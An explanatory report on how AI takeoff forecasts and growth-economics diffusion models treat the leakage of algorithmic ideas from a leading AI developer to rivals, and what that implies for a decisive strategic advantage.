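# How AI takeoff models and scenarios represent the spread of algorithmic ideas to rivals

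## What these forecasts have to assume about rivals

Forecasts of AI takeoff describe the period in which AI systems that automate AI research raise AI capability from roughly human level to far beyond it. Some forecasters expect this to take decades, because chips and factories take time to build, while others expect about a year. The forecasts include mathematical models, simulations and stories with dated events, and much of this work focuses on the leader, the developer or country with the most capable AI. But the leader's rivals, or followers, learn from it through leakage, which is any flow of its algorithmic progress to them, whether through publication or spying.

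The leakage of ideas matters most to the prediction that the first developer through takeoff could dominate everyone else. If every new idea reached rivals within days, speeding up the leader's research would mostly speed up theirs too. If nothing leaked, a head start of a few months could grow into a lead equal to decades of ordinary research. Forecasters who predict the size of the lead, including those who predict a decisive one, have to assume a rate of leakage somewhere between these extremes, even if they don't mention it.

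### Ideas and chips

AI systems improve partly because developers use more computing power ("compute") and partly because they learn to use it better. The research group Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as improvement in algorithms and model architectures that reduces the compute needed for a given level of performance. One estimate it uses, from computer vision, is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which means that the compute needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Forecasters often combine both sources of improvement into a single number, effective compute. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines growth in effective compute between two models as how many times more compute a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. A developer that doubles its compute and makes its algorithms three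 times as efficient therefore has six times the effective compute.

Algorithmic ideas account for about half of all AI scaling since 2020, according to the blogger Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). Alexander worked on AI 2027, a takeoff scenario with dated events that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025.

The split matters for rivals because ideas are much easier to copy than chips. A follower that learns a better training method can start using it on its own machines almost at once, though it may have to train a new model first. But learning the method doesn't relieve a shortage of chips. In AI 2027, China puts its new chips into one giant site and still has about 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute, roughly as much as a single top American lab. A rival in that position could fall behind even if it knew everything the leader knows.

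Forecasts of very fast takeoff rely on algorithmic ideas because, as *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) points out, a developer can apply a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore ask how fast capability could grow if training compute stayed fixed and AI did more and more of the research. Their central quantity is the AI R&D progress multiplier, which compares the speed of algorithmic progress with AI help to its speed with human researchers alone. If one week with AI help yields what would otherwise take five weeks, the multiplier is five.

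The AI 2027 takeoff forecast guesses that a "superhuman coder" would make algorithmic progress 5 times as fast as it would be without AI. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the coding side of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The guess is 25 times for an AI that matches the best human researcher in the same way, 250 for one vastly better than any human researcher, and 2,000 for superintelligence, which is better than people at every cognitive task. On these numbers, getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year at the median. If a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the forecast's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and the forecast warns that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

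The multiplier measures the speed of research, which differs slightly from the speed at which capability grows, because discoveries get harder. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that humans working alone would typically need about 4 years for the first of these steps, 19 for the next and 95 for the last, so part of the acceleration only offsets the rising difficulty. Even so, at a multiplier of 250, a developer does more than sixty years' worth of human-only research in three months, which would be a short lag between rivals in most industries.

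### What would make a lead decisive

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the prediction of dominance its usual name, decisive strategic advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, quotes the definition as having "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor can meet this definition without using its advantage to dominate the world.

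The definition sets no minimum size for the lead, and how large it must be is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that there is a single level of AI so powerful that it beats anything below it, including the level just before. They suggest that a developer at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind. If they are right, whether the first developer gains such power depends on how closely its rivals can follow.

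Sytsma describes two camps. One expects rivals to invest and imitate until early leads erode, as they have with earlier technologies. The other thinks advanced AI may let a leader entrench itself permanently. People in the first camp can still believe that AI will be transformative, as long as they expect the transformation to spread.

### A lag in months, a gap in capability

People measure how far a follower is behind the leader in two ways, and during takeoff the two measures stop moving together. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level of capability. The capability gap is the difference between their capabilities on a given date, measured on some scale.

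"The rival keeps up" can mean that the rival stays the same number of months behind or the same amount of capability behind, and the two assumptions lead to very different forecasts when the leader speeds up. Suppose two developers each advance by one unit of capability a month, with the follower six months, and therefore six units, behind. The leader then automates its research and begins to advance ten units a month. If the follower stays exactly six months behind, it continues at the old speed for half a year while the gap widens from six units to sixty. The follower then accelerates too, and the gap stays at sixty. If the gap instead stays at six units, the follower ends up only about 18 days behind, because the leader now covers six units in that time.

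*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how a constant lag in time can become a much larger gap in capability. It models an 18-month takeoff on a scale from 0, an AI that automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and about three more to finish. A follower that starts six months behind has a capability gap of only about 0.06. If it is still six months behind at the finish, it is where the leader was in month 12, about 0.29 on Gan's equations, and the gap is 0.71, twelve times what it was at the start. Gan offers the numbers as an illustration, and a different capability scale would change the size of the gap but not the lag, which is one reason people like to quote the lag.

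Gan also uses a third quantity, catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. It can be longer than the lag. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because much of its progress comes from copying and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Catch-up time is the relevant measure for a government that wants to know how long its developers could safely pause.

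### How ideas get out

Ideas spread most openly through publication. The best-known case, cited by a reader in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's later scenario *AI 2040*, is Google's paper introducing the transformer, the design on which OpenAI and Anthropic went on to build. Researchers who change employers spread unpublished ideas, because they remember what worked and, just as usefully, what failed. Some developers release their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough chips can run the model or train it further. Distillation doesn't require released weights, because a follower can train its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers. Spies can obtain algorithmic insights, meaning the methods, recipes and know-how behind a model, from hacked documents or from an insider who remembers them. Spies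 or hackers can also steal the weights themselves.

Weights give a follower a finished model immediately, but not the knowledge of how to build the next one. Insights help with the next one, but the follower must use its own compute and time to turn them into a model. This difference is somewhat smaller during takeoff, because a stolen model that can do AI research can also help develop its successor. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the idea that a thief can always catch up holds only if the thief is skilled enough to use the model and improve it further.

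Security measures also don't protect all the channels equally. A developer can protect its model weights better, but it has a harder time containing an idea that a researcher can remember, and it can't contain one it has already published.

### Five ways to write a rival into a forecast

Forecasters represent leakage in five simplified ways, which they sometimes combine. None models all six channels separately.

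The simplest approach is to leave rivals out. Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast follows only the leading project, which is reasonable for a question about speed but assumes that followers do not affect the leader's pace. The forecast does not predict the size of the lead, so a reader who concludes from a one-year takeoff that the leader will end up far ahead is also assuming that few of the leader's ideas leak.

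Another common choice is a fixed calendar lag. In AI 2027, China is a few months behind as superintelligence approaches. Alexander similarly put openly released models a year or two behind the leading companies in 2025. He reasons that if takeoff also lasts a year or two, then when the leaders' systems pass the human level, the open ones will be only somewhat better than the best systems of 2025, and so no effective check on superintelligence. A fixed lag assumes that the follower will accelerate on the same timetable as the leader, only later. This may overestimate the follower, who might lack the chips to do so, or underestimate it, since a fixed lag rules out the chance that the follower will have more to copy as the gap widens.

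In a model with a diffusion rate, the follower makes some progress through its own research and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by copying the leader. Gan uses a share of about 10.6%. Using a fixed share means assuming that the follower can absorb what it copies however far behind it is, and that the leader does not become more secretive as the stakes rise.

Assuming that the follower copies a fixed share of the gap can leave it further behind than assuming a fixed lag. If the follower in the earlier example copies a tenth of the gap each month, then at six units behind it gains 0.6 units a month from copying and needs another 0.4 from its own research to match the leader's one unit a month. If the leader then speeds up to ten units a month and the follower's own research stays at 0.4, the gap grows toward 96 units, where copying brings in 9.6 units a month and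 the two again advance at the same rate. With a fixed lag, the gap stopped growing at 60 units.

Leakage can instead happen as a single event. AI 2027 combines a lag of a few months with a theft early in 2027, when China steals the top American model and cuts the American lead. Treating leakage as a one-time theft assumes that the thief has the chips and staff to use the model, and that no comparable theft follows. The gap in models closes on the day of the theft, then reopens at whatever rate the leader outpaces the thief. The date therefore matters a great deal, because a model stolen just before the leader's research speeds up tenfold soon becomes outdated unless it speeds up the thief's research too.

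The last encoding is fully shared research, in which the leader's ideas reach everyone roughly as they appear. The AI Futures Project proposes this in *AI 2040*, which it presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) previewed the plan in July. In Gan's account, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 once AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040, with inspectors counting chips and research open to view but model weights still guarded. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes the proposal as, at its most basic level, an arms control deal. The encoding therefore assumes that governments can strike such a deal and check that the other side keeps it. Ideas then give no one much of an advantage, and a lead depends mostly on who has more chips, including any that the inspectors have failed to find.

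## Arguments about whether ideas spread faster than a leader pulls ahead

Each of these encodings rests on a view about whether rivals can learn fast enough to keep up. People have argued about that since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held a long debate in blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve its own system until it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. Near the end of the debate, Hanson called this question "locality" and wrote that it seemed to be the real sticking point.

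### Can one project outgrow a community that shares?

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which builds tools for improving its own tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it could dominate most industries. The nearest real example Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had never made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few key ones, and these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

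Engelbart's team is a weak test of secrecy, though, because it showed its work to others instead of keeping it secret. A company that keeps its own work secret can still read what others publish.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Leaks, shared standards and the need to buy inputs from one another narrow the margin. It widens if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than some earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. They disagreed about how strong each factor would be.

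Yudkowsky gave two reasons to expect little sharing, one of which was speed. Brain size in human ancestors grew fivefold over about five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky guessed that an AI could go from weak and unnoticed to dominant within a few weeks, which would leave rivals very little time to copy anything.

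The other reason was that AIs with different designs would find it hard to share what they had learned. If two of them each form a concept of an apple, they in effect store it in different languages. Hanson answered that commercial software developers try much harder than academics to match standards, and that those who start from scratch alone rarely beat groups that share.

Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on the debate, disagreed about how easily modern neural networks can share knowledge. One pointed out that researchers have moved knowledge between networks, including language models, by averaging their weights. Another replied that this requires the networks to share a starting point and their early training, which is a huge obstacle. But a follower can also learn from the leader through distillation, which works even if the two models differ completely inside,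 or through a leaked training method, which works on any follower's machines. Incompatible designs therefore block only one kind of sharing, and the case for a runaway leader has to rest mostly on speed and secrecy.

Hanson closed by arguing that one project can hardly pull far ahead if AI gets better mainly by accumulating content that many developers share. He thought a project could do so only with a dense series of powerful insights into the basic design of AI, each making the next easier to find. He saw no evidence of such a series, and thought even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, a millionfold gain in all, would be nowhere near enough.

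Recent forecasts of fast takeoff don't depend on rare insights of this kind. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI systems do ordinary research at enormous speed, so a single developer could produce the thousands of small insights that Hanson thought required a community. This weakens Hanson's argument from Engelbart but doesn't affect his argument from leaks. Hanson later wrote, in a passage that *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) quotes, that powerful technologies "long kept secret within one project" are quite rare. However, how long a project must keep a secret depends on how long takeoff lasts.

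### When takeoff is shorter than the lag

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the length of takeoff with the typical lag between competing projects in its fifth chapter. If the leader's takeoff is shorter than its lead over the nearest follower, the leader will generally finish before the follower begins. With a six-month lag, a six-week takeoff would end more than four months before the follower's began. If takeoff took two years, the two projects would both be in takeoff at once for eighteen months.

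The rule assumes that the lag people observe before the takeoff lasts through it. This requires either that no leak lets the follower start early, or that the follower needs so long to use what leaks that the leader finishes first. A theft of the leader's model in the first week would make the rule fail, even if the two projects had been a year apart.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, sets out and criticises Bostrom's reasons for expecting less leakage than usual. Bostrom argued that human organisations lose secrets through disloyal employees, whereas the parts of an AI system could all share the system's goals. He also argued that a rival that watched the leader closely would still need time to switch to the better approach. The loyalty argument applies best to a project that AI already runs, because human staff can still reveal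 secrets or change jobs.

Wu objects that rivals can make their own breakthroughs instead of copying, and that a leader may hit a bottleneck while they catch up. A leader also needs time to turn a breakthrough into power, and rivals can usually learn to resist domination sooner than they could learn to dominate. Wu's example is the atomic bomb. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, the first bomb exploded in July 1945, and having the bomb did not give the United States control of the world. This counts mainly against the step from finishing first to dominating everyone, so Bostrom's comparison could still be right about who finishes first.

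The comparison is also little help in predicting what happens if takeoff lasts longer than the lag. In Gan's illustration, takeoff lasts three times as long as the follower's lag, and the leader still finishes far ahead. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median takeoff of about a year would also outlast a lag of a few months. In such cases the leader's and follower's takeoffs overlap, and the size of the lead depends on what passes between the developers during the overlap.

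### When both are in takeoff at once

The best-known case for expecting a long overlap is *Takeoff speeds* (2018), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who took over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, according to Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. *Takeoff speeds* argues that someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out. The slightly worse AI would already bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

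If Christiano is right, slightly weaker AI will already have transformed the world by the time the first developer builds extremely capable AI. That would make a sudden takeover by an obscure project much less likely. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have most of the human brain's machinery but have never built a space programme.

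Even without Yudkowsky's reply, smooth progress does not guarantee a close race. Christiano argues that a slightly worse system comes before the best one, but this does not establish who has the slightly worse system when the best one appears. A leader's progress can be smooth but so fast that a follower six months behind has a far worse system. Rivals stay close in capability only if their lag is short compared with the time the leader takes to make a large improvement, and that again depends on leakage.

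In a 2019 argument, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2027, granted that takeoff would be gradual, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He reasoned that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have taken over the world. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough. Technology companies quite often have leads that long, he argued, so one of them only has to keep its lead for a few years while everything speeds up.

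In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his simple model, each project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use, and either hoards each discovery or releases it to everyone. A project's lead in time is how long its rival will take to have as many ideas as the project has now.

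If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the leader's lead in time stays fixed while its lead in ideas grows. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp to a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them increases, but on the highway they are still three seconds apart. The 2019 argument works in this case. A three-year lead is still three years long, but once progress is ten times as fast, it contains as many new ideas as thirty years used to.

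Suppose instead that only 10% of the leader's new ideas come from its own laboratory and 90% come from public research. Most of the leader's acceleration then comes from research that speeds up its rival equally. The leader's advantage in ideas grows only slightly, while its lead in time shrinks sharply.

In a hypothetical example, a leader with 90 more ideas than a follower that gains 30 a year is three years ahead. If public research then speeds everyone up and the follower gains 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 more ideas than the follower. Kokotajlo concluded that if the leader produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead through takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

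### Would the lag stay constant?

Kokotajlo's correction shows that a constant lag is a special case, which requires a follower that can accelerate as quickly as the leader and has almost no useful ideas in common with it beyond those they started with. A follower with fewer chips would accelerate more slowly, so its lag would lengthen even if nobody released or stole anything. A follower that shares a large pool of public research would see its lag shorten. Fixing the lag in months amounts to assuming that these influences cancel out.

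Secrecy may become easier during takeoff, which would help the leader. Kokotajlo argued that no country achieved a decisive advantage in the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to steal ideas from whole economies. During takeoff, a single company might need to keep its ideas secret for only a few years or even months. A commenter on the review added that spying and leaking are partly social activities, which may not speed up as much as technology does. If they don't, a developer that is no better at keeping secrets than before will still hoard more ideas in the same time. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it could outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead. He said only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely than in past accelerations.

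Leaks can hold the gap between leader and follower steady only if they speed up along with the research. A spy who copies everything the leader knows once a year keeps the follower within about a year of the leader, but once research is ten times faster, that year contains ten times as much progress. If staff who change jobs carry a fixed number of ideas each month, their contribution soon becomes negligible as research accelerates.

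A company may not be able to afford to hoard its ideas for long. Christiano, replying to the 2019 argument, said that projects usually get to use other people's private innovations by trading with them. A project that sells nothing earns less, buys less equipment and falls behind rivals that do trade. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies already survive for years on investors' money, and that a government could support a secretive project by taxing everyone else. The objection is also weaker when a developer can sell access to a model without revealing how it built the model. Its customers then benefit from the ideas without learning them, except for what they can recover by distillation.

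Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about countries than about companies. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. Kokotajlo still thought a company might do it, perhaps by gaining influence over a government. He guessed that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough. That figure wasn't derived from anything, but it is a reason to estimate the share of a leader's progress that its rivals don't get.

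### Can a thief always catch up?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that countries gain less from racing than they expect, partly because rivals can steal the leader's models. They put AI companies' security at level two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five means withstanding the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. If such states can steal model weights, competitors "may always catch up". Followers can also distil the leader's models. And if extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it. A country that still feared being left behind might turn to sabotage or missile strikes.

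For these reasons, the two philosophers lower the reward for racing alone. In their illustrative table of payoffs, it falls from 4 to 3, the same as when nobody races, so a country gains by racing only if its rival races too. They don't consider the case conclusive, because AI might help developers defend themselves and fast algorithmic progress might still produce a large lead.

During takeoff, theft would have to be very frequent to "always" keep a rival close to the leader. Even a rival that managed a new theft every month could be a month behind, which at a research multiplier of 250 means about twenty years of human-only work. A country short of chips could therefore steal repeatedly and still face the large capability gap that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a decisive advantage may require.

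Frequent theft limits how many months a follower can lag behind the leader, which makes catching up look easy. But as the leader accelerates, each month of lag becomes a larger gap in capability, so the delay has to shrink to limit that gap. Sytsma's RAND report cites this dispute and turns it into an economic model. Suppose the leader's research becomes ten times as fast over the course of a year. Such a model could be used to calculate how quickly the leader's ideas must reach a follower with a given supply of chips for the capability gap to be no wider at the end of the year than at the start.

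## Equations for technology spreading between countries

Economists wrote equations for how a follower learns from a leader decades before anyone applied such equations to AI. Most of them describe countries, and they relate the leader's speed, the follower's ability to copy, and the gap between leader and follower. Researchers can use them to calculate how much faster ideas would have to leak to keep the gap constant as the leader speeds up. The main models produce the same result for that calculation, but their results differ widely when the leakage rate stays the same.

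### A delay, or a share of the gap

The two simplest models come from *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Nelson and Phelps wanted to explain why education makes an economy more productive, and they used American farmers as evidence. Farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations earlier, probably because they could better judge what they read in farm journals or heard from the Department of Agriculture. A farmer with less schooling was wise to wait until better-educated friends had succeeded with a new technique.

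Nelson and Phelps's equations use two levels of technology. T(t) is the level people would use at time t if every new technique spread instantly, and A(t) is the level they actually use. Doubling A raises output as much as doubling the number of workers. Later economists applied the equations to rival countries by letting T stand for the leader's level and A for the follower's. The leader's level grows at a constant rate, g.

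One of the models has a fixed lag:

A(t) = T(t − w)

The follower's technology today equals the leader's technology w years ago, and more education makes w smaller. This equation expresses the fixed calendar lag in AI 2027. As long as the leader's technology grows at a constant rate, the follower's grows at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays constant.

In the other model, the follower closes a share of the gap:

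dA/dt = F(T − A)

Here dA/dt is the speed at which the follower's level rises, and F is the diffusion rate, which increases with education. If F is 1 a year and the leader stops advancing, the follower closes about 63% of the gap in a year. It doesn't close the whole gap because its progress slows as there is less left to copy.

When the gap is wide, the follower has a lot to copy and grows faster than the leader, so the gap narrows. As it narrows, the follower's growth slows until both grow at the same rate, g, and the ratio between them stops changing. The gap is then g/F as a fraction of the follower's own level. The follower never catches up while the leader keeps advancing, and if the leader's growth rate doubles, that fraction doubles unless F rises.

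Nelson and Phelps considered it unrealistic for the lag to stay the same however profitable the unused techniques were, since a follower with more to gain has more reason to hurry. They found the share-of-gap model somewhat more realistic, but called both models "excessively simple" and suggested combining them, so that adoption would depend on a technique's age as well as its profitability. Such a combination might suit AI well, because a follower has a strong incentive to adopt a much better training method but still needs some minimum time to train a model with it.

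### A ceiling on copying

In the share-of-gap model, a follower can grow at any speed if it is far enough behind. Dividing the equation by A gives the follower's growth rate, F(T/A − 1), so a follower with a thousandth of the leader's technology would grow at 999 times F. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, a draft of a handbook chapter that they published in 2005, compared this model with a logistic one:

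dA/dt = cA(1 − A/T)

The follower's growth rate is now c(1 − A/T). Copying can't make the follower grow faster than c, however far ahead the leader is. Benhabib and Spiegel suggest that this limit may reflect the difficulty of adopting technology very different from one's own. They also mention an explanation that economists have borrowed from the study of epidemics, which is that if a technique spreads by contact between people who use it and people who don't, it spreads slowly when there are few of either.

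The share-of-gap and logistic equations give almost the same result for a follower close behind the leader, but they have different long-run consequences. Suppose the follower also progresses through its own research at a rate r, lower than the leader's rate g. In the share-of-gap model, every follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. In the logistic model, this happens only if r + c is greater than g. Otherwise the ratio of the follower's level to the leader's falls toward zero, even though the follower keeps improving and copying.

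Benhabib and Spiegel tested the models on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the leader. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. They used average years of schooling to represent a country's ability both to invent and to copy. A single equation covered both models, with a parameter s that equals −1 for the share-of-gap form and 1 for the logistic form.

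The main estimates of s were 2.3 and 3.2, neither statistically distinguishable from 1. But the evidence that s was above zero was significant only at the 10% level. Using average schooling over the period instead of schooling in 1960 moved the estimate close to 1 and made it too imprecise to rule out zero. The results are therefore only weak evidence for a ceiling on copying.

The estimates also implied that a country needed a minimum level of schooling to keep up with the United States, an average of 1.78 years in 1960. Of the 27 countries below this threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel found this reassuring but did not consider it a formal test, and the threshold came from the same data. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years because Americans had more schooling, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

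The rise in the threshold is more relevant to AI than its level, since a rival AI developer has little in common with a country where adults average less than two years of school. In the logistic model, a follower can drop below the threshold because the leader speeds up, even if the follower's own r and c stay the same. If r + c is 3, the follower can keep up with a leader that grows at a rate of 1 or 2 a year, but not one that grows at 10.

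Setting s to zero gives a form that is linear in logarithms. The follower's growth rate from copying is k × ln(T/A), where k is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. In other words, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap per unit of time, with the gap measured in doublings. An 8-fold gap is three doublings and a 64-fold gap is six, so a follower 64 times behind grows twice as fast from copying as one 8 times behind. In the share-of-gap model, it would grow nine times as fast. The log-linear form puts no ceiling on this growth rate, but a wider gap raises it much less than in the share-of-gap model.

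### Copying as an expense

Followers in these equations copy for free. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995 working paper; journal version 1997) adds a cost of copying. In its model, a country advances by adding new kinds of goods that its firms use in production. The leader invents these goods, and the follower pays to copy them. Copying is cheaper than inventing while plenty of ideas remain uncopied, but its cost tends to rise as they run out, so the follower's growth slows as it approaches the leader. In the long run, the leader's discoveries determine how fast the whole world grows.

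Benhabib and Spiegel showed that the form of this cost determines whether a follower can fall behind permanently. Let B be the follower's stock of goods as a fraction of the leader's. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's version, copying one more good costs ηB^σ, where η and σ are positive constants. This cost approaches zero as B gets smaller, so a follower that falls far enough behind can always copy cheaply enough to match the leader's growth. Benhabib and Spiegel then tried a cost of η/(1 − B), which also rises as the follower catches up but never falls below η. This produces the logistic form, in which a follower that can't afford enough copies even at that minimum cost falls behind permanently.

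The choice between the forms therefore depends partly on whether copying has a minimum cost. It probably does for AI developers, because a developer that obtains a complete training recipe still has to pay for the training run. However, the minimum may fall over time, since many algorithmic insights reduce the compute needed to train an equally good model.

Barro and Sala-i-Martin conclude that when countries protect intellectual property poorly, leaders have too little incentive to invent and followers have too much incentive to copy. Nelson and Phelps took the growth of T as given, so forecasters who apply the Nelson-Phelps equations to AI assume that leakage doesn't discourage the leader from investing.

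### What happens when the leader speeds up

The following example is original to this report. Suppose the leader's technology grows at a continuously compounded rate of 1 a year, which multiplies it by about 2.7 every year. That is close to the 2.5-fold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Epoch AI estimated from computer vision. The follower does no research of its own and has half the leader's level of technology.

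All four forms can describe a follower that stays at half the leader's level. The leader takes 0.693 years to double, so the fixed lag, w, is 0.693 years, or 8.3 months. The share-of-gap form needs F = 1, the logistic form c = 2, and the log-linear form k = 1.44. As long as the leader keeps growing at the same rate, all four forms predict the same levels, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the two developers.

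Now suppose the leader automates its research and its growth rate jumps from 1 to 10 a year, while the follower's copying parameters, w, F, c and k, stay the same. The table shows the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's.

| Form | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 1 year | Eventually | Eventual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 19 | 180 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8.3 months |
| Share of gap | 8.5 | 10.8 | 11 | 11 | 2.9 months |
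| Linear in logarithms | 13 | 49 | 235 | 1,024 | 8.3 months |
| Logistic | 16 | 123 | 6,700 | No limit | No limit |

With a fixed lag, the leader's capability doubles ten times, a 1,024-fold increase, in the 8.3 months before the follower begins to accelerate. In the share-of-gap form, the gap rises from 1 to 10 times the follower's level, so the leader's capability becomes 11 times the follower's. The leader grows 11-fold in 2.9 months, so the follower is fewer months behind than before, even though the capability gap is larger.

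With the logistic form, the follower's lag in calendar time never settles. The follower can't grow faster than 2 a year, while the leader grows at 10, so the lag eventually increases by almost ten months every year.

In the log-linear form, the follower's lag gradually returns to its old value of 8.3 months. It first shrinks to a little over three months, because the follower immediately starts copying faster and is still passing through capability levels that the leader reached slowly. A year after the jump, the lag has lengthened to about six and a half months, and it continues toward 8.3. Someone who measured only the lag three months after the jump would think the follower was catching up, although the capability gap had already grown more than sixfold.

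These differences are large enough to change a forecast. At its old pace, the leader would have needed 2.4 years to open an 11-fold gap and 6.9 years to open a 1,024-fold one. From the same observations of the two developers, a forecaster could reasonably call the larger gap decisive and the smaller one not. The differences matter less if the fast growth is brief. The highest figure in the table is a little more than twice the lowest after three months, but about 600 times the lowest after a year.

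If the leader speeds up tenfold, leakage also has to become ten times as fast to keep the follower at half the leader's level. This is the only result that holds for every form of the equation. In the fixed-lag form, the lag has to fall from 8.3 months to 25 days. In the other forms, F, c or k has to rise tenfold.

Giving the follower some research of its own doesn't necessarily help it. Suppose half of its original growth came from its own research and half from copying. It would still have started at half the leader's level, but with a lower diffusion rate, because copying supplied only half of its growth. If its own research doesn't speed up, it ends up 20 times behind in the share-of-gap form instead of 11. In the log-linear form it ends up more than 500,000 times behind, with a lag of about 16 months. If its own research also speeds up tenfold, it again ends up 11 times behind in the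 share-of-gap form and 1,024 times behind in the log-linear form. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of a follower's growth has come from copying, as well as how far behind the leader it has been.

The scale used to measure capability can matter as much as the equation. In the earlier example, where the leader sped up from one unit of capability a month to ten, a follower that copied a tenth of the gap each month ended up further behind than with a fixed lag. If each unit is a fixed percentage improvement, this rule is the log-linear form. If units instead measure the level of technology itself, as in Nelson and Phelps, the same rule is the share-of-gap form, which in this example leaves the follower much closer than a fixed lag does. The assumption is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster specifies the scale.

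The evidence from countries doesn't settle which form of the equation is right for takeoff. Benhabib and Spiegel could compare countries at very different distances from the United States, which helps show whether copying has a ceiling. But their data included no period in which the leader's growth suddenly rose tenfold, so they couldn't observe whether followers' ability to copy would change in response.

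### What determines how well a follower copies

The constants w, F, c and k summarise a follower's ability to learn, which the growth economists linked to schooling. Research on companies applies more closely to AI developers. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

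Firms acquire much of this knowledge as a by-product of their own research, which produces new ideas and also helps them use other people's. It is therefore misleading to add a follower's own research and its copying as if they were independent, because a firm that cut its research would probably lower its diffusion rate too. By this reasoning, a follower like the one in the example, which does no research and still copies steadily, would be rare in practice.

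Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could simply buy the ability to absorb new knowledge. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, because much of what they need to know is specific to the firm and unwritten. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new information in that field. It misses early signs of important developments, and catching up costs more by the time it notices them. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". It resembles the logistic case in which a follower drops below the threshold, except that the firm's own decision causes it.

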